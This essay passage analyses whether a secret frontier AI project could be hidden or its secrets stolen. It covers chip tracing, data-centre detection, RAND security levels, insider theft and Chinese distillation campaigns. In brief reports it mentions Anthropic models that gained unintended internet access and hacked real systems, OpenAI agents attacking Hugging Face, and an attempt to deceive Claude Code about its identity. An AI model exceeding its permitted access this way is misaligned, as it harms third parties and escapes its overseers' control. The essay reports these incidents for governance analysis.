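The case for an international project is strongest if a large intelligence explosion follows AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project might then gain so much power that it became, in effect, a world government. A group of democracies would be less likely to turn into a dictatorship than one country, because the others could resist a member that became authoritarian. Forethought admits that the founding membership would be unjust to most of the world's population. It has also become more hesitant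 about the idea, because it now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

### The facts in dispute

Whether secrecy protects people or endangers them, and whether several projects are safer than one, depends partly on facts that people can investigate: whether anyone can hide a large AI project, whether its secrets leak, how close its rivals are, and whether outsiders can check a developer's claims without learning how to copy its work. If outsiders can check those claims safely, a government could supervise either one project or several, and the public would depend less on the good intentions of the people in charge.

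## Whether a large AI project could be hidden altogether

A publicly known company can hide what its best model can do. A government or company could also try to hide the whole project, so that outsiders wouldn't know there was a developer to question. That is much harder, because training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, buildings, specialists and money, and each of these leaves traces.

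### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, discloses almost nothing about its work. In 2025 its website held little more than a 223-word mission statement, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. SSI discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. Job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering its offices. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* noted that in August 2026 outsiders still didn't know how SSI's AI system was designed, how the company was training it or when it would be ready.

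But they did know quite a lot about the company. By then it had raised $7 billion and hired more than 50 people for its offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. On 27 July, SSI and the chip maker Nvidia had announced a partnership that included a $5 billion investment and access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin hardware. In late August, one of its investors said SSI would launch its first model within days, but the company doesn't appear to have done so by December.

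SSI had to approach investors for money and a chip maker for hardware. A government could pay from a secret budget and order its own companies to supply the chips, so a project that nobody knows about is more likely to belong to a state than to a start-up.

### Chips and their purchase records

Chips leave the best paper trail, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today.

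Researchers can therefore start from the number of chips produced and trace where they went. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But the limit doesn't apply if a government secretly uses a known company's chips.

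Purchase records can be detailed. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists individual Chinese contracts, including one for a university's facial recognition server. American rules require exporters to find out who ends up with their chips, but C4ADS warns of gaps in enforcement.

Smugglers have used such gaps on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that they took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting accounted for nearly 300,000, less than half the median estimate. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody noticed. The smuggled chips could be spread among many ordinary businesses, so the total isn't evidence of a single secret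 project.

### Power, cooling and buildings

The largest data centres are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing hardware. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824 MW. Cooling and other equipment add at least another fifth or so to a data centre's power needs. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

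Epoch finds possible sites through company announcements, news, databases and social media. It then studies satellite images, permits and company documents, and sometimes drone or thermal images. If it knows the type and number of chips at a site, it multiplies the number by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise it estimates the power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity is probably between 740 and 1,450 MW.

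This is weak evidence about secret sites, because Epoch usually starts from something the owner or the press has published. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the sites Epoch had identified held only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch wasn't looking for most of the other sites, since it concentrates on those planned to reach at least 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States.

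Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the signs of a data centre fade as it shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling | Data centres worldwide at least this large | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly |
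| 1,000 | 1 MW | Often air-cooled, like many other buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Little to see outside a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | Not from its appearance |

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more, but a state could also make a site harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment could hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

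Electricity use might not reveal a large AI data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Analysts could look for that load on the power grid, but a state might secretly generate the power itself, since reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. It could also build underground, and methods that detect the digging may not distinguish a data centre from a tunnel or a bunker. Some people have suggested hiding data centres underwater, and Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether heat, sound or images could reveal them.

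None of this would hide a national project on the largest scale. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considered a project using about 7.4 gigawatts, seven times as much as New Carlisle. It found that the United States could supply the energy and that chips were more likely to limit the project.

### Staff and money

People can expose a project that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect whistleblower programmes to work even if a developer splits its training over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart also mention spies, accidental leaks and interviews by international inspectors. Several proposals include monitoring where AI researchers work, since it might be a warning sign if a group of well-known specialists stopped publishing and changed jobs.

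But a smaller site needs fewer people, and AI systems that do research could reduce the number further. AI may also help those searching for hidden projects. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood analysts with disinformation, which would make human sources more important.

Spending is hard to hide if many organisations are involved. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a five-year plan for data centres while officials were still drafting it. Bloomberg's sources named the agencies involved, the state companies that would run most of the sites and the likely sources of funding. But China may not have tried very hard to keep the plan secret, and a military programme would involve fewer people. States have kept large programmes secret before,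 as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

### What makes hiding easier

The biggest long-term problem for detection is that the same capability takes less and less computing power. Suppose a model now needs a 1,000 MW data centre for a training run of fixed length. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a project with the same chips would need 333 MW after one year. Scher and Thiergart add that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. With both improvements, the power needed falls by a factor of about 4.8 (3 × 1.6) each year.

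| Years from now | Power needed with today's chips | Power needed with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1 | 333 MW | 208 MW |
| 2 | 111 MW | 43 MW |
| 3 | 37 MW | 9 MW |
| 4 | 12 MW | 2 MW |

On these assumptions, in three years a training run that now needs one of the world's largest data centres would fit into a site that satellites might miss. The hidden project would have to discover or steal the better algorithms, and it would still be three years behind, though the delay matters less if the model is already dangerous. A state willing to wait can also use a smaller site for longer. A 100 MW site could do in two and a half years what a 1,000 MW site does in three months.

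A project could spread its training over several sites, each too small to attract attention. But more sites mean more staff, suppliers and network connections. If each of 100 sites had an independent 1% chance of exposure in a given year, the chance that at least one would be exposed that year would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Baker and colleagues think that tracking chips from one owner to the next would still work against a scattered project, but that searching for the buildings would become less useful.

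Outsiders could learn less from foreign suppliers' records if a project used domestic chips. The plan Bloomberg described would rely on Chinese companies for at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, and would link China's data centres by 2028. Outsiders would then need to know what Chinese factories produce and which of the linked sites a secret project was using.

Hiding the work inside an ordinary cloud service might be easiest. Cloud companies own nearly all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Someone who finds a data centre and identifies its owner may therefore still not know who is training what there, as Epoch acknowledged in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A state could rent computing power through several front companies and make its research look like commercial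 work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only two would require cloud providers to check their customers' identities.

### Estimates for a covert state project

The AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power China could hide in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the hidden project later.

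Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, said that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The 1.5% left hidden would be just above the top of the range, so it is closer to a bad case than to a best guess. The post also reported the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret project with so little computing power would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

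That delay depends on the agreement. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of the scenario explained that it limits progress in algorithms, which can spread to hidden projects, and lets legal developers advance mainly by using more chips. A reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. If it could rediscover them, the delay might be much shorter. The scenario's supporters also want the agreement to start early, because a hidden project would be much more dangerous if the intelligence explosion were well under way.

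A hidden cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need almost 2,000 MW if it used H100s, and nearly 500 MW even with chips four times as efficient. The state would have to keep the chips out of the records and then run them for years without anyone noticing the power use, the buildings or the staff. The chips would also wear out, and a commenter on the scenario thought most would break after about five years. The same commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at more than 70%, but this was a personal guess that wasn't based on a model.

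There are few estimates of how long a covert project could stay hidden. If the chance of detection were 10% each year, independent of other years, a project would have a 41% chance of being discovered within five years and a 65% chance within ten. At 20% a year, the chances would be 67% and 89%. A project that needs a decade is therefore much more likely to be discovered than one that needs two years. Cheaper training reduces the time a project needs.

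The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. Its estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. Without an agreement, inspectors couldn't visit Chinese data centres, and China might be able to hide more.

Other studies are more encouraging about the sites that governments declare. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) concluded, even under pessimistic assumptions, that verifying rules for AI in data centres seemed possible within a few years of serious effort. One of their schemes would install special verification hardware in those data centres, but this wouldn't help with a site that no inspector knew about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogued 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including a group aimed at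 covert projects, but ranked them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits rather than by measured detection rates.

### What would settle the question

Governments could start by finding out who has the chips that Epoch couldn't trace. If most of them turned up in known data centres, few would be left for a large hidden project. Tracking every new chip from the factory would keep the number of untraced chips from growing, and the search could concentrate on older ones. The records would have to cover users as well as owners, because a complete list of owners wouldn't expose a project that rents its computing power.

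A government could test how well AI sites can be hidden by building or disguising sites of several sizes, telling only a few officials where they are, and asking independent analysts and its own intelligence agencies to find them. The trial would measure how many sites they found, how long it took and how many ordinary buildings they wrongly suspected. Researchers would need to repeat it as training required less power. If analysts could reliably find a 100 MW site but not a 10 MW one, whether a project could stay hidden would depend on how soon 10 MW was enough to train a dangerous model.

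## Whether AI developers can keep their secrets

The frontier AI developers are well known to people who follow the field, but they try to keep their weights, methods and experimental results secret. How much a leak matters depends on what the recipient gains. Stolen weights provide a working model, while a stolen method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. A rumour may reveal only that something is possible.

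| Route | What the recipient usually gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A working model | None publicly confirmed against a closed frontier developer |
| Insiders | Methods and plans, or weights if the insider can reach them | A Google engineer convicted in January 2026 |
| Staff changing employer | Methods, often carried in their heads | xAI's lawsuit against an engineer who joined OpenAI |
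| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | Moonshot AI's alleged use of Claude data to train Kimi K3 |
| Accidental publication | Whatever the company exposed, often a method | The source code of Anthropic's Claude Code |
| Talk to the press | Knowledge that something exists or is possible | Reports about unreleased models |

### Weights and methods

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites press reports of one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The reports concerned Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a model that its developer meant to keep closed.

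Weights are easier to guard than methods because they are large and a company can keep them in a few places. RAND put the size of a frontier model's weights at several terabytes. If a data centre's hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take 23 days, which would give the company time to notice.

Such a limit does not protect an idea that fits into a few lines of code. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts how outsiders might obtain a developer's methods. The experts worried most about leaks through people, and some said that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study lists 44 routes, and even amateurs could use several of them, including exposed passwords and former employees.

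A company can also publish a method by mistake, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it exposed the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. This kind of software is built around a model and helps it carry out long tasks. A competitor could copy parts of the design for its own model, but it couldn't run Claude without the weights.

Journalists mostly learn that a secret project or model exists. For example, when insiders said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, rivals learned that such models were possible, but not how to build them.

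### Insiders and former employees

The best-established legal case is against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Federal agents arrested him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing, on China's behalf, thousands of confidential pages about the company's AI, according to a Reuters article in The Indian Express. Anyone who received the documents learned about Google's methods but did not get a finished model.

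The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, is much less advanced. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced his arrest for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing said he had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company.

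Prosecutors charged Alfozan only under a federal recording statute. His lawyer pointed out in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that they did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and called the allegations "wholly out of character". A conviction would not show that any state obtained OpenAI's technology.

The alleged use of the AI tool matches a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had described in July. An internal assistant with broad access can show employees information they weren't supposed to see, and it can greatly reduce the amount a spy has to read.

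Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company's internal access controls had been lax for years. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared collection, so anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The collection's complexity may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Some employees took their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, and came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

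OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls, and that the shared collection contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models. It also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people said it had not done so before.

Outsiders have also broken into OpenAI's systems. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4, though OpenAI said the intruder had reached only internal chat channels open to the whole company. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members. In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including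 the shared code.

Anthropic had a similar problem in October, when a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the accessed data included business contacts and basic user records. The two accounts differ on how much the intruders could have learned about Anthropic's methods.

Most people who carry knowledge out of a company do it by changing jobs, not by spying. xAI sued an engineer who had moved to OpenAI, and OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that departing employees took confidential files. Even if a court orders someone to return files, they still know which experiments failed. That knowledge may be worth a lot to a rival, which can skip those experiments.

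### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 study, RAND defined each level by the attacker a developer at that level could probably stop. The figures below describe the largest operation in each class.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
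| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an employee has less money but much better access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

At SL5, RAND expects only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most here because protection against state agencies begins at SL4. RAND thought the most capable countries could run SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year. Ten million dollars is also cheap for what a state might get, since GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, about eight times as much, and a newer model would have cost more.

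Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to rely on leaks or guesses. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions, according to Daily Sabah.

If the rating is right, neither company could count on stopping an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency, let alone a top-priority one. Security "just below" SL3 would also fall short of the first level designed to stop disloyal employees. The rating probably concerns weights, which RAND's original scale covers. The 2026 study proposed a separate scale for methods, and a company could be at level 4 on one scale and level 2 on the other.

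Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, gives a more detailed account of one company's weaknesses. The company conceded that its after-the-fact monitoring doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to ai.rud.is (2026). An employee who exploited one of these gaps might leave little evidence for investigators.

Anthropic also described an incident it learned about from an outside tip in April. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access lasted several weeks, and that for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.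 Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and said nobody had taken weights, which would have let them keep a copy of the model.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in the same report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Some of those incidents are also evidence about whether the company would notice a theft. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that the company found out only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. In three cases the models had hacked real systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in an outside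 company's test environment.

This was an accident, whereas a thief would have tried to avoid notice. Nobody outside Anthropic had formally reviewed the Risk Report. The trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for an external review but didn't.

### Distillation

When a company sells access to a model, customers can distil it by training their own model on its answers to millions of questions. They don't learn how the developer built the original, and they need a reasonably good model to start from, but they can save much of the work of discovering what good answers look like.

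In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say this breached the American companies' terms of use and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique, but describe these campaigns as the core of the firms' development strategy.

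Some of the allegations are quite specific:

- Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.
- Alibaba improved its models' programming and customer-service skills.
- MiniMax used Claude Code to write its own software, and tried to trick it into believing that it was a MiniMax product.
- StepFun worked on coding and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision.

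Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models step-by-step reasoning.

According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". But the embassy speaks for the government, and its statement doesn't address what any of the six firms did with particular models.

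The advisory has at least one problem with its dates. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek drew on a list of models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the period wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so using that model is little evidence that Moonshot obtained a secret.

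It's also hard to tell how much the Chinese firms gained. Frontier developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny share. They could be a much larger share of the data for post-training, where a good set of worked answers can teach a model a new skill. The agencies call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining data by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, and analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Distillation may be only part of why the headline figure is so low.

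American officials have also questioned how closely the copies match the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He added that distillation can strip out safeguards.

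American companies have distilled each other's models too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models*.

The agencies advised developers to look for suspicious accounts and either subtly alter the answers those accounts receive or quietly move them to a weaker model. A wrongly suspected customer would then unknowingly pay for worse answers. Distillation is also the one route that a developer can close almost completely by keeping a model in-house, because outsiders can't question a model they can't reach. That protects the model's abilities from rivals but widens the disclosure gap.

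### What better security costs

The first two of RAND's levels for protecting methods add little to ordinary good practice. At level 3, employees start to notice the restrictions. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, and might require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting of staff, strict compartmentalisation, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights.

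Some of these measures may also require government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first version of detailed requirements for data centres.

Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. His view fits the former employees' accounts, and there is an economic reason to expect companies to put speed first. Suppose a theft would cost a company $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and that better security would reduce the chance of theft by 25 percentage points. The security would save the company $500 million on average and society as a whole $2.5 billion. If it also cost the company $1 billion by delaying its products, the company would reject it, even though the total benefit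 would be two and a half times the cost.

Competition can encourage some kinds of security, because a company has a strong commercial reason to keep its methods from rivals. Public embarrassment can also change priorities. According to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Citing a Financial Times investigation, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees can't enter. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees.

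Stricter vetting can also harm a developer. Anthropic told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, so it has good reason to check applicants carefully. But China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, and some American officials regard Chinese employees as a security risk. A developer that stopped hiring Chinese researchers would lose many honest ones, some of whom might go to work for its Chinese competitors.

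### Whether states learn more than the public

Kokotajlo expects AI developers to keep their secrets from the public but not from a capable state. If he is right, a secret project would give up the benefits of public scrutiny without keeping its lead over the country its developers fear most.

The reported security ratings and the break-ins both support the first half of his claim. In the break-ins, a few researchers with a commercial AI model reached systems that an intelligence agency would presumably also want to reach. AI may make this worse, because RAND's levels are based on attackers with a certain number of skilled people, and a small group with good models could do the work of a larger one.

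None of this shows that a state has the weights of a frontier model. The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence against it, but probably not much. Hacktron and Cathedral announced their own break-ins, which a foreign intelligence service wouldn't do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

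Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. Hearing of no such theft should lower that estimate to 17% if 80% of these thefts become public, but only to 47% if 10% do.

The distillation campaigns are better evidence that developers have kept some secrets. A firm that already had the weights of Claude Fable 5 would have less reason to collect its answers on an industrial scale. But this is evidence only about the firms. An intelligence service might keep stolen weights to itself, or want them for cyberattacks rather than to help a company build a product.

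Security that eventually fails can still protect a developer's lead. If a rival would discover a method within six months anyway, the developer needs to protect it only for those six months. Weights also lose value as better models replace them, so a state that takes two years to break in may find a model that its own companies have already surpassed. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is more convincing for a project that a state has made its top priority, and AGI would probably be one.

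The public knows about several models that companies never released, either because insiders talked or because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic, for example, revealed in its Risk Report that it had an internal model, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. But the public usually can't get enough detail to judge whether such a model is safe. A capable state's spy with access to internal documents might get that detail, along with the developer's methods.

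### What evidence would settle it

Developers could hire independent teams to try to steal a harmless file guarded the same way as the real weights. Each team would have the people, time and money that RAND assigns to one class of attacker, and some would start with an ordinary employee's access. A regulator would receive the results, including how long each theft took and whether the company noticed. Several successes by SL4 teams would be much stronger evidence for the Financial Times' account than two anonymous sources are, and repeated failures would be evidence against it.

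It is harder to test whether a company's methods have leaked, because they aren't contained in a single file that someone could steal. The company could plant distinctive false results in restricted documents and watch for signs that outsiders had used them. Finding such signs would prove a leak, but there might be none even after a leak, since a careful thief might check a result before relying on it.

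Intelligence agencies may already have some evidence on whether developers can keep their secrets. If American or British agencies have found that a foreign state has a developer's weights or internal documents, they could tell the developer, and tell the legislature how many such cases they have found, without revealing how they found them. For each case, they could also record when the foreign state got the information, when the developer found out and when the public was first told that the model existed. If foreign states regularly knew about models months before the public did, Kokotajlo would be right that secrecy hides them from the public more than from foreign states.

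## How close the projects are, and how much they hold back

A secret is worth more to a developer that is a year ahead than to one whose rival is about to make the same discovery. The size of the lead also matters for safety, because in Armstrong and colleagues' race model the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Outsiders can measure leads only by comparing released models, and by late 2026 at least two companies were holding back stronger ones.

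### Leads between released models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a language model's results on many tests into one score. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed on top the longest in that period, for just over three months.

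These figures count models, so in some of the 17 changes a company may have overtaken its own earlier model. They still suggest the leading developers work in parallel. Training and testing a frontier model usually takes longer than seven weeks, so a company that takes the lead that quickly had probably started work on its model before it saw the one it beat.

Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. It first estimated the lag at three months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025, and Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on two narrower kinds of task.

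| What Epoch measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General capability, 2025 estimate | 3 months (7 ECI points) |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months (8 ECI points) |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The public benchmarks understated the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. Part of that difference could be an error, because private testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance.

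The lag also depends on when it is measured. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts back from an open model's release to the day a closed model first scored at least as well. On that measure GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. This is the smallest lag the model will ever have, because it was measured at release. If no better open model came out in the next four months, the lag would grow to 7.4 months.

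These comparisons also limit how far behind China could be, because a Chinese company, Z.ai, makes the GLM models. When the best open-weight model is Chinese, China's best released model trails by no more than the open-weight lag, and the gap may be smaller if a Chinese company sells a better closed model. Chinese developers would then trail by at most six to seven months in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. Their general lag is probably at most about four months on public tests, or up to twice that if private tests are more accurate. Distillation may partly explain why the gap is this small.

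These scores cover only released models. A company that tests its models longer before release will look further behind than it is, and a Chinese military project would not appear at all.

### Independent discovery

Rivals can reach the same result at about the same time without copying each other. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge and enough able people.

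The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that many discoveries have only one discoverer because everyone else stopped looking once that person published. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, since it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Merton's explanation for those, that other people stop looking once a discovery is published, is also hard to test. But if he was right, secret projects should duplicate each other's discoveries more often, because they don't publish the results that would lead others to stop looking.

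Cryptography has a well-known example. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, but its lead lasted only four years, because three researchers at MIT rediscovered the method in 1977. The British government didn't tell the public about Cocks's work until 1997.

The number of developers greatly affects how likely it is that more than one will find the same idea. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of finding a certain idea within a year. If at least one finds it, the chance that another does too is 18% with two developers and 79% with eight.

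Frontier developers use similar chips, read the same papers, hire each other's staff and train the same general kind of model on ever more computing power. This overlap should make coincidences even more likely than if they worked independently. If new abilities appear in other companies' models at about the same log-perplexity as in OpenAI's, any developer that reaches that level will probably find them, even without looking.

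A four-month lag is consistent with both independent discovery and copying, so the two are hard to tell apart. The longer lag in cybersecurity might be a sign of copying. Closed models often refuse to help with hacking, so a firm that trains on their answers would learn less about it. But less computing power or poorer training data could produce the same pattern. Internal records would be better evidence, since they could show that a company had a result before its rival's model was available to copy.

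Better security could lengthen the leader's lead if rivals mostly copy its work. It would do much less if they mostly discover things for themselves, and a developer that wanted more time for safety work would then need an agreement with its rivals.

### How long developers keep capabilities to themselves

In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay, Kokotajlo guessed that the disclosure gap is typically three to nine months, but he gave no data. Several cases from 2026 have at least one date that is useful for estimating the gap.

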